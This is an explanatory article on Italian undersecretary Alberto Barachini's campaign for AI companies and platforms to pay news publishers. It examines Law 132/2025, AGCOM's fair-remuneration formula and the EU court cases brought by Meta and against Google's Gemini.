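# Alberto Barachini on AI, copyright and fair remuneration for news publishers

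## Who is Alberto Barachini, and why does he say AI companies should pay for news?

Alberto Barachini is an Italian journalist and politician who has been responsible for information and publishing in the government since late 2022. He argues that companies that use journalism to train AI or answer people's questions should pay those who produce it. Since 2021, Italian law has required online platforms to negotiate payment with news publishers whose articles they use. That law predates ChatGPT, and Barachini's argument is largely that its principle should extend to AI.

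Barachini was a journalist before he entered politics. Born in Pisa in 1972, he began reporting for the Tuscan daily *Il Tirreno* in 1994 and moved five years later to Mediaset, the private television group. He presented the TG4 news and reported from countries including Iraq, Albania and the United States, according to his official biography from the Prime Minister's Office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri). He won a Senate seat in March 2018 for Forza Italia, the centre-right party of Mediaset's founder, Silvio Berlusconi, and the government named him undersecretary on 31 October 2022.

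As an undersecretary, Barachini is a junior member of the government. His department runs state support for the press, convenes experts and drafts proposals, but he cannot make law alone. Parliament votes on bills and budgets, the communications regulator AGCOM sets the criteria for what platforms owe publishers, and much of copyright law comes from the EU. At his first hearing before the Chamber of Deputies' culture committee, Barachini called Parliament's role fundamental (*Audizione del Sottosegretario con delega all'editoria*, 2022). This was partly courtesy, but it also accurately described the limits of his powers. Four years later, he was still looking for cross-party votes for his main proposal.

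### Two uses of an article, and the law on them

AI companies use journalism in two ways. They copy articles, usually in enormous numbers, to train a model, adjusting it until it predicts language well. Once the model is built, their systems continually retrieve or summarise articles to answer users' questions, as search engines do when they place an AI-written summary above their links.

Training an AI model on a publisher's archive deprives the publisher of a licence fee it might have charged and may help build a rival product, but the copying does not in itself take away readers. Using articles to answer people's questions can, because someone who finds the answer on the results page has less reason to open the article. The publisher then loses the advertising view and the chance to sell a subscription, and this loss recurs with each day's news.

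Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive created the press publishers' right, which lets news publishers authorise or refuse platforms' online use of their publications for two years after publication. The right does not cover links or very short extracts. Italy wrote it into Article 43-bis of its copyright law and added a duty to negotiate fair remuneration (*equo compenso*). The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted this type of scheme on conditions, in a ruling that La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana called a victory for publishers.

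The directive also covers text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works to extract information. AI training usually falls into this category under EU law. Anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it, even for profit, unless the owner has opted out by expressly reserving the right. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. A publisher that doesn't opt out has in effect allowed the copying and can't claim payment for it. Opting out gives the publisher a right it can offer to license, though AI companies don't have to buy a licence.

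Opting out may not keep articles out of AI answers. An essay in the cultural magazine Doppiozero calls it an illusion, because blocking the crawlers that collect text for AI does not guarantee that articles stay out of answers drawn from the ordinary search index. A publisher could leave that index too, but it would then disappear from search. The essay's language is heated, but it describes a practical dilemma that helps explain why publishers want a payment rule and not just a right to refuse.

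### The argument as Barachini has made it

Barachini wanted platforms to pay for news before he said much about AI. When AGCOM approved its regulation on fair remuneration in January 2023, he called it an important step forward and hoped for "virtuous" deals between rights holders and platforms that would also pay local publishers, as Quotidiano di Ragusa (2023) reported from the news agency Italpress. Generative AI had entered the discussion by that November, when he spoke at Glocal, a journalism festival in Varese. He urged Europe to approve its AI rules before the European Parliament dissolved for elections, and remarked that platforms took different views of "dumping" on content, according to VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale è addestrata dall'uomo. È questo il vero pericolo* (2023). Dumping normally means selling below cost to push out rivals. The remark was brief, but he plausibly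 meant that a platform that gets articles for free can always undercut the newspaper that paid for them to be written.

Barachini made the premise that reporting is expensive clear in an interview with Italpress about his visit to the United Nations in New York, where he spoke about AI and the media on 12 April 2024 (La Voce di New York, 2024). He said that a deepfake, meaning a convincing fake image, voice or video, costs very little to make and spreads everywhere, while a credible newsroom costs a great deal to set up. He concluded that "we must help" those who produce responsible information. At that stage he was comparing newsrooms with people who make deepfakes, and only later with AI companies that sell answers.

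He gave the rest of his reasoning most fully in November 2026. In Milan on 23 November, he said publishers and journalists spend heavily to produce original content, which the big digital operators then distribute "in pills", or bite-sized pieces. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* quotes him as blaming the sector's impoverishment partly on "theft or minimal payment". In Rome three days later, he said distribution systems take original content, underpay for it or do not pay at all, and so draw citizens away from the original source. The agency Adnkronos carried those remarks, and OlbiaNotizie's *Manovra, Barachini all'Adnkronos* reprinted them.

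If the domestic press grows too poor to do its work, Barachini said in Milan, Italy "will be told by others", meaning international players with their own interests and none in making public-interest content visible. He tied this danger to hybrid warfare, in which states use disinformation and similar means alongside or in place of arms. He also called information the thermometer of a country's health. So he fears publishers' losses mainly because of the harm they would do to the public.

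On 23 June 2026, Barachini opened a conference in Rome on fighting piracy by saying that protecting copyright "is the future of the freedom of the web". Zazoom's *Giornalismo Barachini* (2026), relaying the *Gazzetta del Sud*, reports that he added that piracy's damage to revenue could keep young people out of creative work, and that web companies sound cooperative in conversation but then do nothing of substance. These remarks fit his case for paying publishers less neatly because they were about piracy, and the step from copyright to freedom needs explaining. Presumably he means that the web will have few independent voices if nobody can earn a living from original work. Others have long held the opposite view, because copyright is a power to stop people copying. Opponents of the press publishers' right, for example, argued while the directive was being negotiated that the right would hinder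 the circulation of news.

Then, on 21 October, he made the demand in its plainest form, quoted in the headline of Italpress' *Editoria, stop allo strapotere dei colossi tecnologici* (2026) as "pay for the content used by artificial intelligence". But in his remarks the following month, as the agencies reported them, he never names AI, referring instead to platforms, digital operators and distribution systems. That description fits an AI search summary well but is a poor fit for a company that only trains models on old articles and distributes no news.

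### How well the factual claims hold up

Barachini offers no figures to show that original reporting costs more than copying it, but the claim hardly needs proof. Because that cost alone doesn't mean anyone owes publishers money, his argument depends mainly on his next claim, that digital companies take the work and pay little or nothing for it.

This is a fair description of the publishers' complaint. Spur, a group of British publishers, makes the same charge about AI training. It says developers have scraped reportage, investigations and archives without common standards for permission or payment, and that this weakens the economic model of professional journalism, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Those publishers stand to gain if people believe them. "Theft" is also a stronger word than the law supports in many cases. Unpaid mining may have been legal where the developer had lawful access and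 the publisher had not opted out. Copyright also protects an article's wording but not its facts, so an AI summary in new words can give readers most of what they wanted from the article without infringing copyright. Barachini's complaint is better described as one about a gap in the law, which is how he treats it when he pushes for new rules.

Measurement could settle only the claim about lost readers. Giacomo Lasorella, AGCOM's president, supported that claim in July 2026 when he presented the regulator's annual report to Parliament. La Repubblica's *L'IA impoverisce l'informazione, pluralismo a rischio. Giganti web paghino gli editori* reports him as saying that search engines are becoming answer engines that give people a ready-made synthesis and deny them access to a range of sources. Zazoom's digest of the article (2026) adds the warning that AI risks reducing traffic to news sites.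 Lasorella has less at stake than a publisher does, but his statement describes a risk and doesn't show how many visits Italian newspapers have lost.

Better data exist for the United States, where the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When a Google results page carried an AI summary, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. The gap is large and in the direction Barachini would predict. But the study covered all kinds of searches, not just news, and people may click less on the kinds of searches that trigger summaries even when no summary appears. The data are also well over a year old, the products change every few months, and the results may not hold for Italy.

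Italian publishers are behaving as though the threat is real. They have asked AGCOM to step in over AI's use of their work, and many are changing their approach to search by structuring articles so that AI systems can understand and use them, according to Politecnico di Milano research cited by La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. These steps show what publishers expect, but they are weak evidence of how much publishers have lost. Those restructuring their articles are also betting that appearing in AI answers is worth something to them.

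Few dispute that publishers' income is shrinking, but the cause is much less clear. In November 2026, FIEG, the federation of newspaper and magazine publishers, described a deep crisis, with falling revenue and a growing competitive imbalance that it blames on the big platforms (il Giornale, *Riffeser (Fieg): l'editoria auspica la stessa attenzione e la stessa rapidità*). The journalists' professional body, the Ordine dei giornalisti (2025), described falling print and digital sales, fewer readers and declining trust as worldwide trends, and attributed them to the web, social media "and, today, artificial intelligence". AI is the most recent of these causes, and newspapers were losing buyers long before people could ask a chatbot for the news. Nobody in this debate has separated AI's share of the damage from the rest.

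Snag-Confcommercio, a newsagents' association that supports Barachini, said newsstands account for almost 90% of publishers' sales revenue, in a statement that OlbiaNotizie carried alongside his remarks. Newsagents have an interest in stressing this, and the figure leaves out advertising. But if the figure is roughly right, most of what Italian publishers earn from selling news does not depend on clicks from a search page. AI summaries would then harm current sales less than online advertising and the digital subscriptions that publishers hope will replace print, though that would still be a serious loss.

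The warning that others will "tell" the country is both a forecast and a value judgement. For now, AI answers about Italian affairs rely heavily on what Italian reporters have written, and the AI companies select and rephrase more than they report. The forecast will come true only if those reporters disappear, which depends on the previous, uncertain step in the argument. Lasorella's worry that one synthesis will replace many sources is stronger in this respect because it doesn't depend on that step.

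Traffic studies cannot settle whether technology companies ought to pay. Someone could accept all of Barachini's factual claims and still think that readers, or taxpayers in general, should support the press. Others could think that a company owes money for using an article simply because it belonged to somebody, even if the newspaper lost no readers as a result. Barachini argues from both ownership and public need, and his emphasis has shifted between them.

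### From copyright towards costs

In 2024 and 2025 he talked mostly about rights. When he described his expert commission's report, which fed into the government's AI bill, to Adnkronos, he listed copyright protection first, ahead of transparency about AI-made content and a new deepfake offence. Italpress reported that, at a seminar on music and AI while the bill was still before Parliament, he said the government stood with SIAE, the Italian society that collects royalties for authors, and with AGCOM in its work for publishers. In June 2026 he was still concentrating on deals, and Il Messaggero's *Equo compenso, l'appello di Barachini* reports that he named the opacity of the large platforms as an obstacle to them. Publishers can hardly set a price for the use of their work if they cannot see how it is used.

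By November 2026, Barachini was emphasizing cost-sharing. On the 24th, he said platforms should "participate in the costs" of producing original information and Europe should move beyond fines that arrive too late to help, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria* report of that day. He would fund this with a share of Italy's tax on large digital services. Unlike a copyright claim, which has to establish who used which article so that its owner can be paid, cost-sharing requires no proof of copying or estimate of lost clicks. It therefore avoids the weakest evidence in his case, but it also weakens the link between the company that used the work and the newsroom that produced it.

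Barachini still makes the older claim. He first demanded payment for content used by AI in October 2026, and a month later in Milan he used the word "theft", which treats that content as property.

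## What did his commission recommend, and what does Law 132/2025 give publishers?

Some of the copyright ideas behind the government's AI bill came from the AI and information commission (Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione), a group of experts in Barachini's department. Its chair, the Franciscan friar and ethicist Paolo Benanti, signed its report, *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, on 25 March 2024. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the commission heard from seven witnesses: the publishers' federation FIEG, the journalists' union FNSI, the Ordine dei giornalisti, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the journalist Fontanarosa. It did not hear from OpenAI but cited the company's argument that good models need copyrighted material.

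FIEG complained that chatbots tend to repeat portions of articles, and warned of lost advertising if search moved from links to answers. FNSI feared for the many journalists who mainly compile material. Google pointed to a tool, available since September 2023, that let publishers keep their sites out of the material feeding Bard, its chatbot at the time. Some witnesses argued that models would get worse if publishers withdrew en masse. The commission accepted this and said it wanted to encourage a market in licences rather than a mass opt-out.

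### What the commission wanted

The commission's main proposal was that Parliament should require AI developers by law to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content they used for training. The requirement would also apply to other companies in the supply chain, including, at least provisionally, those that only deploy someone else's system. The commission allowed for technical limits and for a workable interval between updates, since publishers keep signing new licences or withdrawing their content.

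The EU's AI Act, then in near-final draft, already provided for some disclosure. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must also have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, wherever they train their models. Both duties are in the Act as adopted.

The commission never explained why it thought the summary insufficient, but its reason for wanting a register makes the objection fairly clear. It argued that publishers should be able to check whether someone has used their content unlawfully. The draft Act's explanatory text describes a broad summary with little technical detail. A provider might list its main data collections and describe the rest in prose, and the text allows for trade secrets. A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had used a huge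 archive of web pages, but not whether the archive contained any of its articles.

The commission also wanted to make it simpler for publishers to refuse use of their work. It suggested standard wording, modelled on the *riproduzione riservata* ("reproduction reserved") notice used in Italian newspapers, so that a publisher could tell every developer at once which uses it allows. Online, the notice would help only if it were also machine-readable. For publishers willing to license their work, the commission recommended model contracts and collective licences, in which one body negotiates for many publishers. Small local papers would presumably gain most from these, because they have little bargaining power alone.

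The commission also proposed that AI systems identify the sources behind their answers. It conceded that generative models struggle to do this, but saw some promise in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it writes. It wanted publishers to time-stamp their articles digitally, possibly with a blockchain, so they could show where a text came from and who owned it. A research group at the Politecnico di Milano time-stamped the commission's own report.

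The commission was much more cautious about payment. It thought that fair remuneration could apply to AI, but recommended only monitoring it, because the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the Italian scheme. It also saw a technical obstacle, since each AI answer would have to be attributed to particular articles automatically and in real time. Still, it argued that protecting copyright might not be enough to keep copyright owners in business, and that measures to rebalance the market in their favour were essential. Barachini's later argument for cost-sharing starts from a similar premise.

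### What the law contains

The Senate gave the bill final approval on 17 September 2025. The Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), Italy's official journal, published it as Law 132/2025 on 25 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

Under Article 3(5) of Parlamento italiano's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. This matters to publishers because it rules out a compulsory register of training content, which would have been an additional obligation.

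Article 25 amends the copyright law of 1941 in two places. It limits protection to works of *human* intellect, including those created with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort. A reporter who uses AI to tidy a draft therefore keeps the copyright in it. A stock market bulletin that software produces with no human contribution has no author under this rule, so a publisher that automates its pages may have less to license.

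The other amendment matters more for payment. A new Article 70-septies permits people to copy works and extract text and data from them through AI, including generative AI, if they have lawful access and comply with Articles 70-ter and 70-quater. Those two articles, in Italian law since 2021, contain the EU's exceptions for text and data mining:

- Article 70-ter covers scientific research by bodies such as universities and museums. Owners cannot opt out of it.
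- Article 70-quater covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit, unless the owner has opted out. The person mining may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires.

Neither exception requires payment for mining. The commission's report lists a negotiated fee among the conditions for mining, but Article 70-quater and the directive article it implements contain no such condition.

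Article 70-septies gives publishers no new right. If anything, it weakens their argument that the 2019 directive's mining exceptions were never meant to cover generative AI, because Italian law now names generative AI expressly. The new article leaves the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, untouched, so part of the argument survives. Under the treaty's "three-step test", an exception must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A publisher could argue that training a rival news service fails that test, but persuading a court to limit an exception that the legislature has just confirmed would not be easy.

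Article 26 makes it a crime to breach the two mining articles by copying or extracting text or data from works online or in databases, with or without AI. The offence falls under Article 171 of the copyright law, where the basic penalty is a fine of between €51 and €2,065. That would hardly deter a large AI company. The offence could be more useful for getting evidence, since prosecutors can seize records that a publisher suing on its own would struggle to see.

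Article 4, the provision most directly about journalism, requires that the use of AI in news not harm the freedom and pluralism of the media, freedom of expression, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. Barachini's worry about who will "tell" the country fits under this principle, but the article sets no penalty for violating it and creates no right to payment. Article 5 commits public authorities to making high-quality data more available to companies that develop AI. That does not necessarily mean free access to newspaper archives, but it is a different priority from the publishers'.

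The phrase *equo compenso* appears in Article 24 of the law, where it refers to the fees of professionals who take on risks by using AI, not to payments for news.

### The decree on training data

The law left one opening for stronger rules in Article 16, where Parliament authorised the government to write comprehensive rules on the use of data, algorithms and mathematical methods to train AI. The government was to define the rights and duties of anyone who uses data in this way, provide for damages and injunctions, set penalties, and send disputes to the courts' specialised business sections. Here too Parliament ruled out duties beyond the AI Act in the areas the Act covers. But a decree under Article 16 could have given publishers some remedies for unlawful training, which they lack more than anything else.

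The drafting of Article 16 was uncertain from the start. Legislators reworded its subject during the bill's passage, according to the record of the final debate in the Senato della Repubblica (2025). A document of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, suggested reviewing the wording of the clause on when such rules are necessary.

The government had twelve months from 10 October 2025. On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two decrees, which Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026) described as covering security, training in the sense of education, and civil and criminal liability. Both have since become law:

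- Legislative Decree 160/2026 took effect on 30 September. It includes a new offence, Article 437-bis of the criminal code, which Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* presents as the first general instrument on the safety of AI systems. Despite the word "training" in the headline, the offence is about safety and not about copying articles.
- Legislative Decree 179/2026 adapts Italian law to the AI Act. The cabinet approved it on 4 August, as Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026) reported, and it took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*.

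Both drafts used the powers in Article 24, not those in Article 16, according to Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), the opinion that Italy's privacy regulator had to give on them. Article 24 is a separate authorisation concerned mainly with applying the AI Act and punishing illicit uses of AI. The government's authority under Article 16 expired on 10 October 2026 unless it sent Parliament another draft. The law allows 60 extra days if Parliament's time to comment on such a draft ends less than 30 days before the deadline, or after it, so the last possible date would be 9 December 2026.

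The second decree does cover training data, in a way that could hurt publishers. Chapter IV of the draft that the government sent to Parliament in July, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), repeats the words "data, algorithms and mathematical methods" from Article 16 but deals with companies' confidential information. According to Garante Privacy's summary, Article 49 of the draft adds the data and algorithms used in AI training to the trade secrets that the industrial property code protects, provided they meet the code's usual conditions. A developer could claim that its selection of articles is a trade secret, even though articles that anyone can read online are not secret themselves. If Article 49 reached the final decree unchanged, AI companies have a new reason to refuse the kind of disclosure that the commission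 wanted to make compulsory.

### Two newspapers and one developer

In a hypothetical example of how the rules work, a commercial developer copies the free-to-read online archives of newspapers A and B in March 2026 and trains a model on them. A has had a valid, machine-readable opt-out since January 2025, but B has none.

A can sue for infringement, because its opt-out takes the copying outside Article 70-quater. It can ask for an injunction and for damages, which an Italian court may set at no less than the licence fee the developer should have paid. It can also file a criminal complaint under the new offence. The commission said that in such a case the owner challenges the use before a civil court, and the other side then pleads the exception. A must therefore prove that it owns the rights and that the developer copied its articles. It will also need a dated record of its opt-out to defeat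 the defence.

Proving the copying is the difficult part. A's server logs may record visits from the developer's crawler, or the model may reproduce recognisable passages. But the developer could have taken the articles from a dataset that someone else compiled, or from a site that republished them with no opt-out. If the developer copied them in 2023, before A opted out, the copying was probably lawful and A is no better off than B. If it copied them on servers in the United States, A must first persuade the court that Italian copyright law applies. The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs covers training abroad, but regulators enforce it, and it does not by itself give A a claim for damages.

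B cannot claim anything for the training itself, however useful its archive was. It would need to show some other fault, for example that the developer kept its copies longer than the mining required, or that the chatbot reproduces B's articles at length, which is a separate use from training. B could also try invoking the three-step test. Opting out today would protect it only against later copying.

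A register would have helped A far more than B, since it would have shown A what the developer had used without creating any debt to B. The commission observed that legislators sometimes help the weaker party in such disputes, for instance by reversing the burden of proof, as Barachini now proposes. Law 132/2025 does not do this for copyright. Article 24 let the government adjust the burden of proof in civil liability cases, but tied that power to the AI Act's classification of systems and the duties that go with it, which does not easily suit a claim about copied articles.

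### How much of the commission's list survived

| Commission's proposal, March 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory register of news content used in training | No. Article 3(5) excludes duties beyond the AI Act, so the EU summary is all that publishers get |
| Sources identified in AI answers | No specific duty |
| Model contracts and collective licences | No provision |
| Standard opt-out wording | No. The law relies on the existing opt-out and sets no format |
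| Time-stamping of articles | No provision |
| Monitoring of fair remuneration | No provision, and no right to payment for AI use |
| A national AI authority or agency | Yes, in Article 20 |

The one clear success concerns institutions, but Parliament gave the job to two existing bodies, the digital agency AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN, and gave neither a specific task on behalf of publishers. Little remains of the register except in Article 5, which steers public bodies' purchasing platforms so that buyers can favour AI models with transparent training methods. That might influence a company that wants government contracts, but it gives newspapers no access to the company's records.

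Parliament also reversed the commission's priorities. The commission had called the use of works in training the more urgent copyright problem and left the status of AI-generated works for later study. The law changed the definition of authorship but, on training, referred to the existing 2021 rules. Its main addition on training was the criminal offence, which the commission had not recommended.

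### Barachini's defence and the critics

Barachini defended the bill in April 2025, after it first passed the Senate, at the seminar on music and AI where he backed SIAE and AGCOM. Italpress reported that he called it proof that the government was protecting copyright in every sector, and said Italy was working with European rules to find solid norms that could develop as AI did. He then turned to the deepfake offence. The final law sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes harm by spreading deceptive AI-altered images, video or voices of a person without consent. The law supports his claim about copyright much less than his remarks on deepfakes, at least for publishers who hoped to be paid.

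The objection that the law largely restates EU rules is hard to answer on mining, because Article 70-septies relies almost entirely on exceptions that Italy had already adopted. Riccio (2025), a professor of comparative private law at the University of Salerno, made a different criticism the day after the final vote. The cabinet had approved the original bill on 23 April 2024, before the EU finally adopted the AI Act, and he said this timing caused numerous mismatches with the Act in terminology and substance. The two criticisms are somewhat in tension, because the easiest way to remove a mismatch is to follow the EU text more closely, which would make the law restate more of it.

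The government has answered by stressing how early and broad the law is. When the cabinet approved the draft decrees in June 2026, its spokesman, undersecretary Alfredo Mantovano, said Italy was the first nation with comprehensive national rules on AI and that the rest of Europe seemed less advanced (Santucci, *Il Cdm approva la normativa sull'IA. Ecco cosa prevede*, 2026). That does not help a newspaper that wants a fee. A better reply would be that Italy had little choice, because the AI Act applies directly in every member state and the copyright directive obliges each of them to have the mining exceptions. Parliament therefore could not simply have made developers pay for mining that EU law permits.

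That reply applies only to the register and any general right to payment. Model contracts, standard opt-out wording and time-stamping would have placed no new duty on AI companies. Barachini's department could promote all three without waiting for Brussels, and most of the work would not need a new law.

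## What has happened between publishers and platforms over fair remuneration?

Italian publishers' right to negotiate payment from online platforms survived a legal challenge from Meta in 2026, but it is still unclear how far the right covers AI. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on this, but an adviser to the court said in November that chatbots may infringe the press publishers' right when they use articles to answer questions, and that training a model falls outside the right.

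### How publishers claim a fee

Under Article 43-bis, a publisher, alone or with others, can ask any platform that uses its articles online to negotiate a fee. AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di individuazione dei criteri di riferimento* (2023) sets out the procedure. Platforms can still use "very short extracts" for free. AGCOM defines these as any portion that leaves the reader needing to consult the full article, and sets no fixed length.

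The platform must supply the data needed to calculate the fee. If it doesn't within 30 days of a request, AGCOM can fine it up to 1% of its Italian turnover. The platform also cannot make the publisher's content less visible in search results while they negotiate.

If a publisher and a platform have not agreed after 30 days, either has another 60 days to apply to AGCOM. They can also go to the ordinary courts. Each side makes AGCOM an offer, and within 60 working days the regulator decides which one meets its criteria. If neither does, it sets the sum itself. Because AGCOM can do this, both sides have less reason to make moderate offers than if it had to pick one of the two.

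In July 2024, AGCOM set a fee for a platform other than a press-review service for the first time. It calculated what Microsoft owed for using articles by GEDI, then the publisher of *la Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, on its search engine Bing, after rejecting both companies' offers. One commissioner, Elisa Giomi, voted against the decision. The announcement by AGCOM (2024) explained the method but didn't give the amount, so it was little help to other publishers in pricing their own claims.

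AGCOM's *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell'equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA* sets out the formula:

*fee = rate × (platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's articles − publisher's advertising revenue from readers the platform sends)*

AGCOM sets the rate, up to a maximum of 70%, using seven criteria. The most important is how often people view or interact with the publisher's articles on the platform, followed by the publisher's online audience, the number of journalists it employs and its spending on technology. The fifth is the platform's own spending on displaying news, which can lower the rate. The last two are compliance with professional codes and the publisher's years in business.

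In an example with invented figures, a search engine earns €100,000 a year from advertising linked to a newspaper's articles. The readers it sends bring the newspaper €40,000 in advertising, so the fee is calculated on the remaining €60,000. The search engine owes €30,000 at a rate of 50% and €42,000 at the maximum rate of 70%. Article 43-bis entitles the journalists who wrote the articles to share between 2% and 5% of the fee, or €600 to €1,500 at the 50% rate.

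If the newspaper gained more from the visits than the search engine earned from the articles, the base would be negative and the newspaper would get nothing. The platforms' claims about the value of news therefore matter. Search companies told AGCOM that news produces only a tiny part of their advertising revenue, because advertisers buy keywords and seldom want those used in news searches. Social media companies said users would readily look at something else if there were no news. Both claims are plausible but serve the companies' interests. AGCOM acknowledges that news also brings platforms benefits that advertising figures miss, such as more users and more data about them, but the formula leaves these out. It also ignores any subscriptions that publishers sell to readers sent by platforms, which works in publishers' favour.

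AGCOM also excludes articles that publishers themselves post on social media. A newspaper can therefore charge Meta for articles that other people share on Facebook, but not for its own posts.

### Meta's challenge

Meta asked the regional administrative court in Lazio to annul the regulation and set aside Article 43-bis. It argued that the duties Italy had added to the EU directive, and AGCOM's power to set the price, conflicted with the directive and with Meta's freedom to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Lazio court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

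The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), issued on 12 May, accepted a right to fair remuneration on three conditions:

- The fee must be payment for permission to use the publications.
- Publishers must be able to refuse permission or give it for free.
- A platform that does not use the publications must owe nothing.

The court also accepted the duties to negotiate and share data, and the ban on reducing visibility during talks. It reasoned that only platforms know what they earn from using articles, which leaves publishers in a weaker bargaining position. The rules restrict Meta's freedom to conduct a business, but the court thought the restriction appeared justified, subject to checks by the Italian court.

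The Next Web's *Meta loses Italian publisher pay case at EU's top court* reported that the ruling had settled the question in publishers' favour. Rosati (2026) was right to be more cautious in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, because the judges had left the Lazio court to decide whether Italy's law met the three conditions.

Without waiting for that decision, Barachini on 17 June called the ruling a turning point in negotiations between publishers and platforms, according to Zazoom's *Barachini* (2026), relaying Quotidiano.net. Il Messaggero reported that he also appealed for steps to make agreements easier. The ruling removed a good reason for platforms to delay, since few companies would willingly pay under rules that a court might soon strike down. But it did not set a value for articles, and platforms had already been required to negotiate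 since 2021.

Publishers shared Barachini's complaint about opaque platforms. In the European Publishers Council's *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), chairman Christian Van Thillo said publishers could not negotiate with dominant platforms on equal terms without transparency.

The Lazio court then rejected Meta's action. FIEG's president, Andrea Riffeser Monti, welcomed the decision on 9 October and called for AGCOM's rules to be fully applied, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Regional court decisions can be appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

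The third condition lets platforms avoid paying by no longer showing news, as Meta did in Canada in August 2023 in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. Italy's ban on reducing visibility covers search results during negotiations, and the Court of Justice's ruling does not oblige a platform to carry news indefinitely. Google would find it much harder than Facebook to do without news, because people expect a search engine to find it.

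### Whether the right covers AI

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google in Budapest over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles, and that Gemini had reproduced them for users between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

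Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An advocate general proposes a solution to the judges, who need not follow it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions on training. There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of press publications, the kind of use the press publishers' right covers.

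Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, added that the text and data mining exception generally allows training without payment. He also rejected the argument that copyright law's three-step test calls for a narrower reading of the exception, though he said some of his views on such hypothetical matters were provisional. If the judges adopt his reading, newspapers that never opted out will lose their best remaining argument that they should be paid for training.

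Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on the use of articles in chatbot answers. He considers it an online use when a chatbot retrieves an article from the web and builds an answer from it. That use can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to such an extent that the reader no longer needs the original. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them.

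The second test closely resembles AGCOM's definition of a very short extract, since both depend on whether the reader still needs the article. But Szpunar's test also requires recognisable wording, so a well-paraphrased AI summary would not infringe the right on this ground.

Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) called the opinion a setback for Google, which it was on chatbot answers, but Szpunar largely sided with AI developers on training. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer told the March hearing that its model "constructs text probabilistically" and that there was no evidence it had reproduced particular articles. The lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely rule out such reproduction.

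Others object to the opinion's economics. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which Schrepel says no competition authority has found. This criticism seems fair for Google, because it is hard for publishers to leave its search index.

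Before the opinion, the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences dominated by foreign multinationals, without settling whether creators consent or how to share the revenue. The largest AI companies can afford licences that a small European competitor cannot, so a payment rule could strengthen the position of the companies publishers complain about.

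The case was still under deliberation in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Even if the judges follow Szpunar, AGCOM would have difficulty applying its formula to AI. The formula can work for AI summaries with advertising beside them. If an AI summary halves the newspaper's revenue from search visits in the earlier example to €20,000, while the search engine still earns €100,000, the base rises to €80,000. At 50%, the fee then rises from €30,000 to €40,000. The newspaper has lost €20,000 in advertising and recovers half of it through the higher fee, and even at the maximum rate it would recover only 70%.

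The formula counts only the platform's advertising revenue, so it does not work for a chatbot funded by subscriptions. It is also not obvious how the formula would apply to training, where a company copies articles once and may earn money from the model for years. AGCOM can revise its regulation to include subscription revenue, but it cannot extend the right to training by changing the formula, because the right does not cover training.

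### FIEG's complaint about Google's AI summaries

In October 2025, FIEG complained to AGCOM under the EU's Digital Services Act about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. AGCOM helps enforce the act as Italy's national coordinator. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai Overviews, Fieg complaint to Agcom*, a European publishers' association was promoting similar complaints elsewhere, hoping the European Commission would open proceedings. Cyber Daily's *Italy's FIEG files complaint against Google for traffic killer AI Overviews* reported that FIEG called Google a "traffic killer" and said the summaries reduced newspapers' visibility and advertising revenue. FIEG also objected to AI Mode, in which people ask a chatbot questions.

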